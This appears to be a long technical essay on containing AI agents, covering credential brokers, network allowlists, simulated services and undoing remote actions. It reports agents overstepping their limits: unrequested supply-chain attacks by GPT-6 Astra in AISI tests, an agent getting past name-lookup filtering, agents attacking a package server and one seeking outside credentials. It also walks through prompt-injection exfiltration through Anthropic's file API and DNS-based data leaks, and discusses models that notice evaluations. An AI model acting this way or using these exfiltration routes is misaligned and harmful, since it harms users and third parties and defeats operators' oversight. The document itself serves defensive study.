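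When a broker adds a stored key to an agent's requests, the agent can do everything the key permits in the requests the broker approves. If a broker had added Crane's token to every request to Railway, the agent would have deleted PocketOS's volume just as fast. The operator still has to limit the requests, the key or both. OpenShell adds each stored key only to requests for a specified host, port and path. Tuttle describes a similar arrangement in which generated code can submit results to one address but cannot read anything else from the same service.

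Docker's suggested set-up for GitHub shows that a broker can hide a key without limiting what it gives access to. The example command uses the token from the developer's own GitHub login, which usually gives access to every repository the developer can use. By default, Docker also makes stored keys available to all of the developer's sandboxes. For the refund task, the developer would do better to create a token for only the repository the task needs and store it for only that task's sandbox.

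The same distinction applies to SSH keys. Docker can connect a sandbox to the program on the developer's machine that holds those keys. Code in the sandbox cannot copy a key, but it can use the program to sign data with the key. An agent could therefore sign a faulty change in the developer's name, and a colleague who checks the signature would see that it is valid.

A broker can also distinguish between runs. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a handler that uses each sandbox's identifier to look up a different key. If one run misbehaves, the operator can revoke its key without stopping the others. OpenAI could not do this on its package server, where many runs shared a credential.

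OpenAI takes a different approach to the key that connects a customer's machine to its Agents API. Code in the sandbox can read this key, but the key can only be used to connect such machines. For other companies' keys, OpenAI recommends a broker. It also warns that keeping a key in a secure store does not help if the operator then copies the key into the sandbox, where the agent can read it.

### Claude's permitted route to somebody else's account

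In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker as well as the user can use a permitted host. He tested the sandbox in which Claude runs code for its users. Its default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of domains that included Anthropic's API, according to *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025).

The attacker hides instructions in a document that the user gives to Claude, a technique called indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* describes how Claude follows the instructions, collects data such as the user's past chats, and saves it to a file in the sandbox. Claude then uploads the file to Anthropic's file service under the attacker's account, and the attacker downloads it. Rehberger notes in his own account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*,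 that this attack differs from the more common leak through a link that Claude displays.

The data went only to Anthropic, which the policy allowed. The attacker's upload has the same host, port, method and path as a legitimate upload by the user, and differs only in the key that identifies the account. Even a policy with method and path rules would therefore have allowed both or blocked both.

A broker that controls the API key can replace whatever key a request contains with the user's own, so that an uploaded file goes to the user's account, where the attacker cannot read it. The broker must also remove any second key in another header. If the agent doesn't need to upload files, the operator can block the upload path and leave the rest of the API open.

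OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic at first dismissed Rehberger's report and later accepted it as a vulnerability. Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (14 January 2026) reports that the same attack still worked on Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with folders on the user's computer. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in an uploaded file that made the agent send confidential property documents to Anthropic's API using the attacker's key. Cowork's virtual machine did not prevent this because the upload used a permitted connection. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability in both products.

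Other allowlists contain hosts with the same weakness. By default, GitLab's agents can contact little more than the customer's GitLab site, but one setting adds a recommended list of more than 100 domains. The list includes a wildcard for Amazon's storage service, where anyone can rent space. GitLab warns that agents could use the listed domains to send data out. GitLab also analysed the security of OpenAI's package server, which became a relay to the internet. According to InfoQ's summary in *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026), GitLab concluded that every permitted service becomes something the agent can attack.

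### Harm from reading

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Opening a file normally takes a GET request, so a read-only rule for the portal would have allowed this.

Read-only access protects records from changes, but these files had to stay secret. Once the agent opened them, they were no longer secret from it or its operator. What an agent reads also becomes part of the model's input, and operators usually keep a transcript outside the sandbox. Deleting the sandbox doesn't delete the copy in the transcript, so somebody has to find it and decide what to do with it.

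A network policy can protect private files on a partly public website only if it specifies what separates them from the public pages. The operator could list the public paths and block the rest, but this requires knowing how someone else's website is organised, and the site may change. The site's owner is better placed to refuse the request because they know which files are private. The operator can reduce the risk by blocking sites that hold personal records unless the task requires them. If an agent only needs a public fee table, the operator can download a copy into the sandbox before the run.

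### Name lookups

Before a program can contact a host by name, it must query a name server for the host's numerical address. That query leaves the sandbox. If the name server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner. An agent can therefore send data to the owner by looking up a made-up name that contains the data, without connecting to the host.

A full domain name can have up to 253 characters. If an agent uses 200 of them for data and each carries 5 bits, one DNS query carries 125 bytes. A 10-kilobyte file of passwords takes 80 queries, which a script can send in seconds.

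When general internet access is off, Cloudflare's sandboxes can send DNS queries only to Cloudflare's own name servers. This stops an agent from contacting a name server of its choice, but a normal name server would still forward unusual queries to the domain owner's server. Vercel checks each requested name against the allowlist, which is safer. The check is weaker if the list contains a wildcard. NVIDIA warns that a wildcard permits lookups for every matching name, and that these lookups can be used to send data out.

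On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's filtering of name lookups. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had also announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

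### What stricter rules cost

Cutting the network connection entirely would have prevented every leak described here, but many agents could not do their work without it. Tuttle says agents commonly need to copy a repository, install a library, call a model, query a database and upload the result. Vercel sells the selective firewall that Tuttle recommends, but these needs match what the agents in earlier cases were doing.

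One compromise is to change the rules during the run. Cloudflare and Vercel both suggest allowing package downloads during set-up and removing that access before the agent's own code runs. This causes few problems if the operator knows in advance what the agent will need. Otherwise, an agent that finds it needs another library partway through has to give up or improvise. OpenAI's agents began attacking the package server in May 2026 when they were missing files, so a stricter rule may lead to more attempts to get around it.

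Asking the developer for permission gives the agent a legitimate way to get access it lacks, but it takes the developer's time. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. It still recommends a new approval every time an agent goes beyond its normal limits, and says a single lasting approval is inadequate. Docker instead keeps an approved destination open until somebody removes the rule.

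A sample log in Docker's documentation lists 42 connections to a model's API and 18 to a package registry. If neither host were on the allowlist, the developer would answer two questions under Docker's approach, one per host. Asking about every connection would take 60 questions, and few people would read the last one carefully. With Docker's approach, though, the agent could use both hosts for anything once the developer approved them. A lasting approval limited to one HTTP method and path would probably protect more than either approach, because the developer could think it through once.

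Decryption can make programs fail if they accept only one particular certificate and the proxy presents another. Docker's earlier version let developers exempt such hosts from inspection, which restored the connection but meant the proxy could check only the host and port. In the current version, if a host has only method and path rules, Docker blocks any connection it cannot inspect. The proxy also handles decrypted keys and private data, so an attacker who takes it over gains more than one who takes over a single sandbox.

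Restrictions on writing will probably disrupt a typical coding agent the least. The agent reads from many hosts but usually delivers its work to one repository, so the operator can block writes everywhere else without affecting most tasks. This would have stopped the AISI agent's pull request and, if the file service counted as a place to write, both leaks through Anthropic's API. Restrictions on reading are more disruptive, because nobody knows in advance which documentation page will explain an error. They are justified mainly where the agent's keys give access to confidential records.

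This judgement rests on how the rules work, because the guides for the five products do not measure how many tasks fail under each kind of rule. An operator can measure it by running the same tasks under two policies. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

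independent runs under each policy. If a rule lowers success from 80% to 60%, for instance because `git` can no longer copy repositories, about 80 runs are enough. A drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090.

The protection gained is harder to measure this way because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic found one intrusion in 23,500 runs. To show with 95% confidence that a new policy has pushed the rate below that, an operator would need about 70,000 runs with no intrusions. Testing the rules directly takes far less effort. Docker advises operators of its cloud sandboxes to attempt a connection from inside and check the log. An operator can do the same with the requests the policy should block: a push to the main branch, an upload with a second account's key, a lookup of a made-up name, and a POST request from each program in the sandbox.

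## Simulated and test copies of remote services

Most network rules only allow or block a request, but an operator can also have a copy of the service answer it, so the agent can continue its task while the real service receives nothing. AISI did this when it tested whether a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack strangers' software projects, as Mythos 5 had done over a live connection in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the results, which AISI published on 28 September, showed that GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of the fully simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

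### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, each a hard hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets and an internet connection that looked like an oversight. AISI ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. A full set is 500 runs, so 29.2% is 146 runs. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

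Most scenarios opened with a compaction message, a summary that replaces the earlier transcript when it gets too long for the model. These summaries described work that had never happened. One listed about 20 failed approaches, including 2,143 attempts to get past a signature check. This let AISI study an agent that had run out of ideas without running one for many hours.

When GPT-6 Astra typed a command, another model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the output a real machine might have returned. The simulation also included GitHub and the maintainers who reviewed the code. GPT-6 Astra researched a maintainer, tested malicious code, registered a false identity and submitted a pull request, but all of this existed only as text in a transcript, and no command reached a real machine. Many runs stalled at a simulated CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out, so longer runs might have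 produced more complete attacks.

AISI had asked for scenarios likely to provoke this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of it, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the model would attack in ordinary use. But the attacks were not confined to a few extreme scenarios. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most out-of-scope behaviour in early tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. If those runs are among the 500, the other 450 contained 120 attacks, or about 27%.

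AISI then added one sentence to the instructions in those ten scenarios: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Unclear instructions therefore explain many of the attacks but not all. In 82% of runs on the ten scenarios, the model asked permission for a specific action. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. This reply was realistic, because common harnesses send the same one when nobody is watching.

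### When a copy makes an action containable

Submitting malicious code to a maintainer was uncontainable in July and containable in September. Let *R* be the transitive reach of the sandbox, and let *E* be the set of systems that the operator discards after the run and that no outsider uses. The operator can contain every action in the run if

*R* ⊆ *E*

that is, if everything the agent can affect is in the disposable set. AISI's simulated GitHub had no connection to the real one, so the agent's effects ended there. The maintainers had to be simulated too. If AISI had copied the website but let a real developer review the code, the agent could still have deceived that person.

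The condition also covers whatever the copy itself can contact. If the model that simulates a service has a working browser, an agent may be able to make it fetch a real page, just as agents used OpenAI's package server. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, for which OpenAI built a tool simulator that could execute code to work out its answers. A simulator like this needs its own sandbox.

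An evaluation can use only the copy, because nobody needs the pull request the agent opens there. A developer who wants to refund a customer must eventually send the request to the real payment company, and the sandbox still cannot contain that request. In everyday work, a copy therefore contains only the trial run, which is useful to the extent that mistakes show up there first.

### A payment provider's test mode

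Payment companies such as Stripe issue separate keys for live mode and test mode. The agent sends the same kinds of requests in both, and the company's own software checks and records them, but in test mode no bank takes part and no money moves. Some made-up card numbers produce an approval and others a refusal, so a developer can test both. The test records stay on the company's servers after the sandbox is gone, but they affect nobody.

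Test mode copies the interface and many of its rules, but not the banks, the customers or the passage of time. In production, a bank may refuse a card because it suspects fraud, or a customer may dispute a charge weeks later. More importantly for the online shop, test mode does not contain the shop's real payments. If the agent has picked the wrong customers to charge for a second refund, its requests will still succeed in test mode, because they are correctly formed and no real customer can object.

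A test payment can also have real effects. Payment companies notify the shop's server when a payment succeeds, and if the developer has pointed test notifications at the live shop, the shop may ship goods that nobody paid for. The operator should keep the live key out of the sandbox. If the sandbox holds both the test key and the live key, containment depends on the agent choosing the test key, and the agent at PocketOS went looking for a credential outside its task.

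### Branches of a production database

A database branch is a separate version of a database that starts with the data as it was at a chosen moment. On storage that keeps a history of changes, such as Neon's, creating one is quick and takes little space. Anything the agent writes goes to the branch.

The main alternative to a branch is a separate development database filled with invented records, which keeps customers' data away from the agent. But invented records rarely include the oddities that accumulate over years of use, such as an order with no customer, and these often cause a change to fail. A branch includes these oddities, but it also includes the original's private data, so any customer address the agent leaks from it is real. A script that emails every customer in the branch will also reach real people unless the operator has replaced the mail service with a copy too.

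A branch does not receive later changes to the original, and none of the programs that use the live database are connected to the branch. Both differences matter in a migration, which changes a database's structure or many of its records at once.

Suppose the agent at the online shop wants the database itself to refuse a second refund for the same order. On Monday morning it creates a branch and finds 12 orders from the past 30 days with two refunds. It writes a migration with two steps:

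1. Move the extra refunds to a table of errors, so that staff can recover the money.
2. Add a rule that allows only one refund per order.

The migration works on the branch. A colleague reviews it, and on Thursday morning the agent applies it to the live database, which the old code has still been using. The result depends on what has happened since Monday and on how the agent wrote the first step.

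| Change since Monday | If step 1 lists the 12 extra refunds | If step 1 moves every refund after an order's first |
|---|---|---|
| None that matters | Works | Works |
| The old code refunds another order twice | Stops with an error, because the new duplicate breaks the rule | Works |
| The shop starts refunding items separately, so an order can properly have two refunds | Stops with an error | Finishes, but treats proper refunds as mistakes |

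The errors in the middle column are a nuisance. If the migration runs as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, the database cancels both steps and the agent can start again. The last result is much worse because nothing looks wrong. Staff will ask customers to return money the shop owed them, and the database will reject proper refunds from then on.

The old code makes 12 double refunds in 30 days, or 0.4 a day. If they occur independently, the probability of at least one new double refund in the three days after the branch is

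1 − e^(−0.4 × 3) ≈ 70%

Testing on a fresh branch an hour before the real migration reduces this to under 2%. The silent failure can still happen, because the migration would also finish without an error on a fresh branch that contained legitimate second refunds. The agent has to add a check for its assumption to the migration. Before moving anything, the migration can lock the refund table, look for orders with more than one refund, and stop unless they are exactly the 12 that the colleague reviewed. The lock keeps other programs from adding refunds between the check and the change.

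Adding the rule can also lock other programs out of the table until the database has checked every record. On the live database, this may stall customers' refunds. The problem doesn't appear on a branch because nobody is waiting to use it.

### Tools emulated by a language model

Many services have no test mode, and an operator cannot branch a database that belongs to someone else. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the tools. Given a tool's description, the agent's request and the earlier exchanges, the model writes a plausible reply. This let the researchers test agents on dangerous tasks without building or contacting the tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid failures in the real world, so nearly a third might have been products of the emulation.

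An emulated tool copies the form of a service's answers but does not run the service's program or hold its data. The model may accept a request that the real service would refuse, or reply as if a file the agent deleted 50 steps earlier still existed. *SynthTools* (2025) reduces such errors by having the model first check whether the request is valid, then write a reply that fits a stored description of the current state. A second model filters out tools whose descriptions are likely to cause mistakes.

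In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) replaced the improvised replies with ordinary code. They set up test accounts on real services, including the workplace platform Lark, and recorded how each service answered valid requests. They also sent requests with missing fields, wrong data types, out-of-range numbers and contradictory settings, because documentation often omits limits and error handling. A language model then wrote a Python program to reproduce the recorded behaviour. The program stores every change, so it can reject a request to add an event to a calendar that does not exist.

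Such code is more consistent than a model that generates each answer, but it can only reproduce behaviour that appears in the recordings. If a service refuses the thousandth message of the day and the researchers sent only 200 while recording, the copy will probably accept the thousandth. Building the copy also required sending requests to the real service, so somebody had to take that risk first, using accounts with nothing valuable in them.

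### Measuring the gap between copy and service

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much an inaccurate copy can distort a result. They had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

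To find the cause, they also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were unchanged, any difference from production had to come from the simulated environment. This difference was the main source of the largest errors, and without it the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An operator can check a test copy in a similar way, by sending it requests that the real service has already answered and comparing the answers.

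OpenAI later used a more elaborate simulator to replay 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A judging model saw each simulated session beside the original and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In these replays, 34 of GPT-6 Astra's sessions were flagged for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In AISI's simulation, however, GPT-6 Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because even an accurate simulation of one situation may predict little about behaviour in another. OpenAI replayed ordinary work, while AISI simulated hacking challenges that the agent had already failed to solve.

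A copy can be easier or harder to attack than the original. AISI's Zero Energy range imitates a fictional company's network with real Windows software. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the range lacks, including employees, cloud identity services and security staff who could respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it worked badly in nested virtual machines. A mistake in the router's settings let a model skip a stage of the attack. These differences made the range easier to attack, but it also lacked the old, neglected systems that many companies keep, which can give an attacker a simpler way in.

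### Agents that suspect a copy

Even a perfect copy can mislead an operator if the agent behaves differently because it believes nothing is real. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether its environment was real. It correctly found a programming error in a simulated CAPTCHA, but it also dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters when it had the proper 64. It sometimes justified attacking on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Within a single run, it could describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another.

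A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model believed its targets were simulated, *a* its attack rate in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. Then

0.292 = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

If *s* was 20%, *b* was at least (0.292 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 12%, even if the model attacked every target it judged to be simulated. If *s* was above 29%, *b* could have been zero. Souly and colleagues do not establish which value of *s* is closer to the truth, and a model that keeps changing its judgment does not fit neatly into either group.

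In an earlier, less realistic version of the test, which OpenAI reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch, the model took out-of-scope action in 60 of 499 runs (12%). If the model attacked mainly because it spotted the simulation, a more realistic version should have produced fewer attacks. The rate rose instead, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because AISI also changed other parts of the test.

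A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured. In OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, the share was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Simulations based on real work seem harder to recognise, but models can still recognise them. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model had mentioned an evaluation. In the remaining tasks, either model may have suspected an evaluation without saying so.

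It is difficult to remove every clue about where an agent is running. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide its location. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A payment company's test key usually contains the word "test", which helps developers but makes test mode a poor way to measure how careful an agent is with real money.

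Restricting attacks to targets the model believes are simulated would not be enough either. Anthropic's models broke into real companies after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation. If a model mistakes one in ten real targets for copies and attacks half of the targets it believes are copies, it will attack 5% of real targets without meaning to harm anyone.

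## Undoing actions on remote systems

A test copy contains an agent's mistakes only until the agent sends the real request. If that request is wrong, many agent tools let the developer restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the agent's earlier state that may include its conversation, files and running programs. Restoring a snapshot can repair the sandbox, but it doesn't undo the request's changes to the remote service.

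### The output commit problem

A payment company records a charge on its own servers, so restoring a snapshot of the sandbox leaves that record in place. The restore can still erase the agent's own record of the charge, if that record was in a file or in a part of the conversation that the harness rewinds. The agent then doesn't know that the charge was made.

In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call a state inconsistent if one system has received a message that another has no record of sending. An operator who controls both systems can restore both, but cannot restore the outside world. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. The output commit problem is that, before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state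 it sends the output from, whatever fails later. One solution is to hold the output until that state has been saved.

For an agent, this means that the harness saves the decision to charge someone before it sends the request. After a crash, the agent restarts from a state that includes this decision. That state may not show whether the request arrived, so the agent has to check.

This rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. An agent can save its state as the rule requires and still charge the wrong customer. The protection also ends if someone deliberately restores a snapshot from before the decision, as the rewind features of agent tools allow.

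### A $40 charge that happens twice

Suppose the agent at the online shop has to charge a customer $40 to recover a second refund. The harness first saves a snapshot. After the charge, the agent checks the shop's accounts, but the check fails because of an error in the agent's script. The harness restores the snapshot, and the agent tries again with a corrected script.

| Step | In the sandbox | At the payment company |
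|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness saves a snapshot | No charge | No charge |
| 2. The agent charges the customer | One receipt for $40 | One charge, $40 in total |
| 3. The check fails | One receipt and an error message | One charge, $40 in total |
| 4. The harness restores the snapshot | No charge | One charge, $40 in total |
| 5. The agent charges the customer again | One receipt for $40 | Two charges, $80 in total |
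| 6. The check passes | One receipt and a passed check | Two charges, $80 in total |

The two states differ from step 4 onwards. By step 6 the sandbox looks as it should, so the customer may be the first to notice the error. If the harness restores the snapshot *n* times, each time after a successful charge, and the agent then charges once more, the customer pays 40(*n* + 1) dollars. The payment company has no reason to refuse the repeated charges, because a shop can legitimately charge the same customer $40 twice.

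### Identifiers that prevent a second charge

The agent can avoid this by attaching a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request. The payment company stores its answer under that key. If another request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored answer and does nothing else. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that this lets a shop repeat a request after a network failure without charging the customer twice. In step 5, the agent would receive the receipt from step 2, and the payment company would still have only one $40 charge.

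This works only if both attempts use the same key. If the agent generates a random key in step 2, the restore erases it and the agent generates a different one in step 5. The harness can create the key before the snapshot, or compute it from details that never change, such as the order number and the purpose of the charge. A computed key also stays the same after a restore to a much older snapshot.

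When a request reuses a key, Stripe compares it with the original request and returns an error if the details differ. So if the restored agent decides that the customer owes $45, it gets an error instead of making a second charge, and has a reason to look for the first one. But Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and treats a deleted key as new. An agent restored from a three-day-old snapshot could therefore charge the customer again even with the right key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises shops that still have no answer after 24 hours to stop retrying and find out what happened to the original request. An agent restored from an old snapshot should likewise look up the customer's charges before charging them.

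Other services may have different rules for idempotency keys or may not support them. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin propose a common format for the web in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, but the proposal was still a draft in October 2026.

### Restored agents that write a different request

Protection against repeated requests usually relies on a restarted program sending the same request again. A language model writes the request from scratch each time, and small rounding differences in the processors can change the text even with settings that should remove randomness.

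*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with a simulated bank that rejects any identifier it has already seen. The agent was Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, and it created its own identifier for each transfer. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent wrote a new identifier and the bank paid twice, which never happened in ten trials without a restore. Ten trials are too few to show that a restore always leads to a second payment, since the result is compatible with a true rate of about 70%, but the comparison leaves little doubt that the restore caused the second payments. The test did not include identifiers created by the harness, so the result is not evidence against them.

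Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and an employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no record of having used it, so the employee can tell it to delete another customer's data. In both of the researchers' attempts, a server that checked only the token's signature accepted it again, while a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse.

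These problems affect more than one product. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reported issues with repeated or leftover effects of tool calls, including duplicate emails and charges. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

As a remedy, they propose a component between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible action outside the snapshot. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log:

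- If the request means the same as an earlier one, the component returns the earlier answer without sending anything.
- If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the component blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
- If it reuses a spent permission, the component warns the agent before the call.

If the comparing model mistakes a repeated payment for a new one, the component blocks it, which causes a delay but loses no money. If it mistakes a new payment for a repeated one, the agent receives an old receipt and treats an unpaid bill as paid. Nobody knows how often either error would happen, because Zheng and colleagues have not built the component. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further by measuring how five agent frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint and supplying a repair for the part that saves and loads checkpoints.

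### Compensating actions and what a refund leaves behind

An identifier prevents the second charge, but if the customer never owed the $40, the shop still needs to offset the first charge with a new action, called a compensating action. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) builds a general method on this idea for database transactions that run so long that they hold up other work. It proposes splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

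Let T₁, T₂, … Tₙ be the steps and C₁, C₂, … their compensating actions. If every step succeeds, the system runs

T₁ T₂ … Tₙ

If it has to stop after step *j*, it runs

T₁ T₂ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₂ C₁

The compensating actions run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. At the shop, the agent could charge the customer (T₁), correct the order record (T₂) and email an explanation (T₃). If the email fails, the agent restores the old order record (C₂) and refunds the charge (C₁). The email comes last because it has no real compensating action, since a second email can apologise but can't undo the customer having read the first.

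Splitting a transaction into a saga also lets other users see each step as soon as it finishes, whereas in an ordinary database transaction they normally see either all the changes or none. A colleague who opens the order after T₂ sees a corrected record and may act on it before the agent changes it back.

The refund returns the $40, but the customer could not use that money in the meantime. If the charge emptied the account, the bank may have refused a rent payment that followed and added a fee. The customer has read the bank's notification, perhaps spent an hour on the phone, and may trust the shop less. The payment company may also keep its fee for processing the charge.

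A refund is also a remote action. If the harness crashes after sending it and then restores an earlier snapshot, the agent may refund the customer twice. The refund therefore needs its own identifier.

### Sandboxes with automatic rollback

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a sandbox that treats each command like a database transaction. It directly runs any command on its list of safe commands and blocks any on its list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project's files. If the command returns an error, the sandbox restores the files from the copy; otherwise, it deletes the copy.

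Yan tested the prototype with a very small language model on a 250 MB Python project. Half of the ten scenarios were valid, and the other half had syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. In 20 attempts of each kind, the sandbox ran every safe command, blocked every destructive one, undid every failed change and kept every successful one. These perfect scores mainly show that the program works as designed. The sandbox had to block only commands it already listed as destructive. It also detects failure only from the command's error code, so a script that deletes the wrong records without an error counts as a success.

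The paper reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction, but its timings do not support that percentage. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra time went into copying files. If copying time grows in proportion to project size, a 10 GB project would add about 73 seconds to every command that needs a copy.

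Yan acknowledges that the method does not cover remote services, because restoring files cannot "un-send" a web request. Yan suggests that future versions should issue compensating actions, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent just rented. The sandbox would then need a way to reverse every request it allows.

PLANARIAN, which Guo and colleagues presented in September 2026, does this for one type of service. It saves what they call a statepoint in four steps:

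1. It waits for running tool calls to finish and freezes the sandbox.
2. It saves the memory of the running programs and a snapshot of the files, storing only what has changed since the last statepoint where it can.
3. It notes its position in a log of all the requests the agent has sent to remote services.
4. It lets the sandbox continue.

A proxy between the agent and the remote service rewrites each request so that it can be undone, so the service does not need its own snapshot feature. The prototype does this for databases that accept SQL, the standard database language. When the agent changes records, the proxy saves their old contents, makes the change, and logs which records it affected, all in one transaction. To go back, PLANARIAN undoes the logged changes in reverse order, then restores the sandbox. The proxy blocks any request it cannot undo.

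PLANARIAN also keeps the agent's conversation and adds a note about the restore. The agent still has a record of its failed attempt, unlike the agents in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

In 50 database tasks, saving a statepoint after every request and rolling back at the end added 3% to the total time. The overhead is low partly because PLANARIAN saves while the agent waits for the language model. The test replayed recorded requests, so it measures speed but not how many tasks would fail because the proxy refused a request. Refusals would probably be much more common with payments or email, for which the prototype has no compensating actions.

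### Undoing without erasing later work

Guo and colleagues guarantee a consistent restore only if nobody else changes the data the agent uses. A shop's live database does not meet this condition. Suppose the agent edits an order at 10:00, the customer changes the delivery address in the same record at 10:05, and the operator undoes the agent's work at 10:10. If the undo restores the whole record as it was before 10:00, the parcel goes to the old address.

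Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested how undoing an agent's action can conflict with later changes in files, databases and Git, a program that tracks versions of code. In one test, the agent created a database table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its original state but also erased the other person's row. Restoring an old copy of a file likewise erased every later edit. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, kept a later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

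The safest way to undo a change to a single record was to restore the old value only if the record still held the value the agent had written. If someone had changed the record since, the undo left the newer value in place. Waghmare and Sufi made all changes one after another, so their tests do not cover an edit saved at the same moment as the undo.

### Five classes of reversibility

An operator can apply stricter rules to actions that are harder to undo, but must first classify each action. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes that take into account who would have to undo the action and what undoing it would cost. A program assigns each tool call to one of these classes before the call runs.

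| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Saving a version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
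| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

Classifying the $40 charge takes judgement. It belongs in R2 if the shop can refund it at a known cost. But Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund command does not mean the consequences are limited. If the charge led to a missed rent payment, that would be a reason to choose a higher class. Restoring a file does not undo disclosure either, as with the data stolen from Hugging Face.

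They classified 536 tools from 20 servers, with help from an AI system. In 738 checks, the program always assigned the class that its rules called for. This confirms that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. One of the two authors also reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. He agreed with the existing class in only 75 cases and chose a higher class in 67 of the other 73. Much of the disagreement was over definitions, such as whether a change counts as disclosed if the service automatically notifies somebody.

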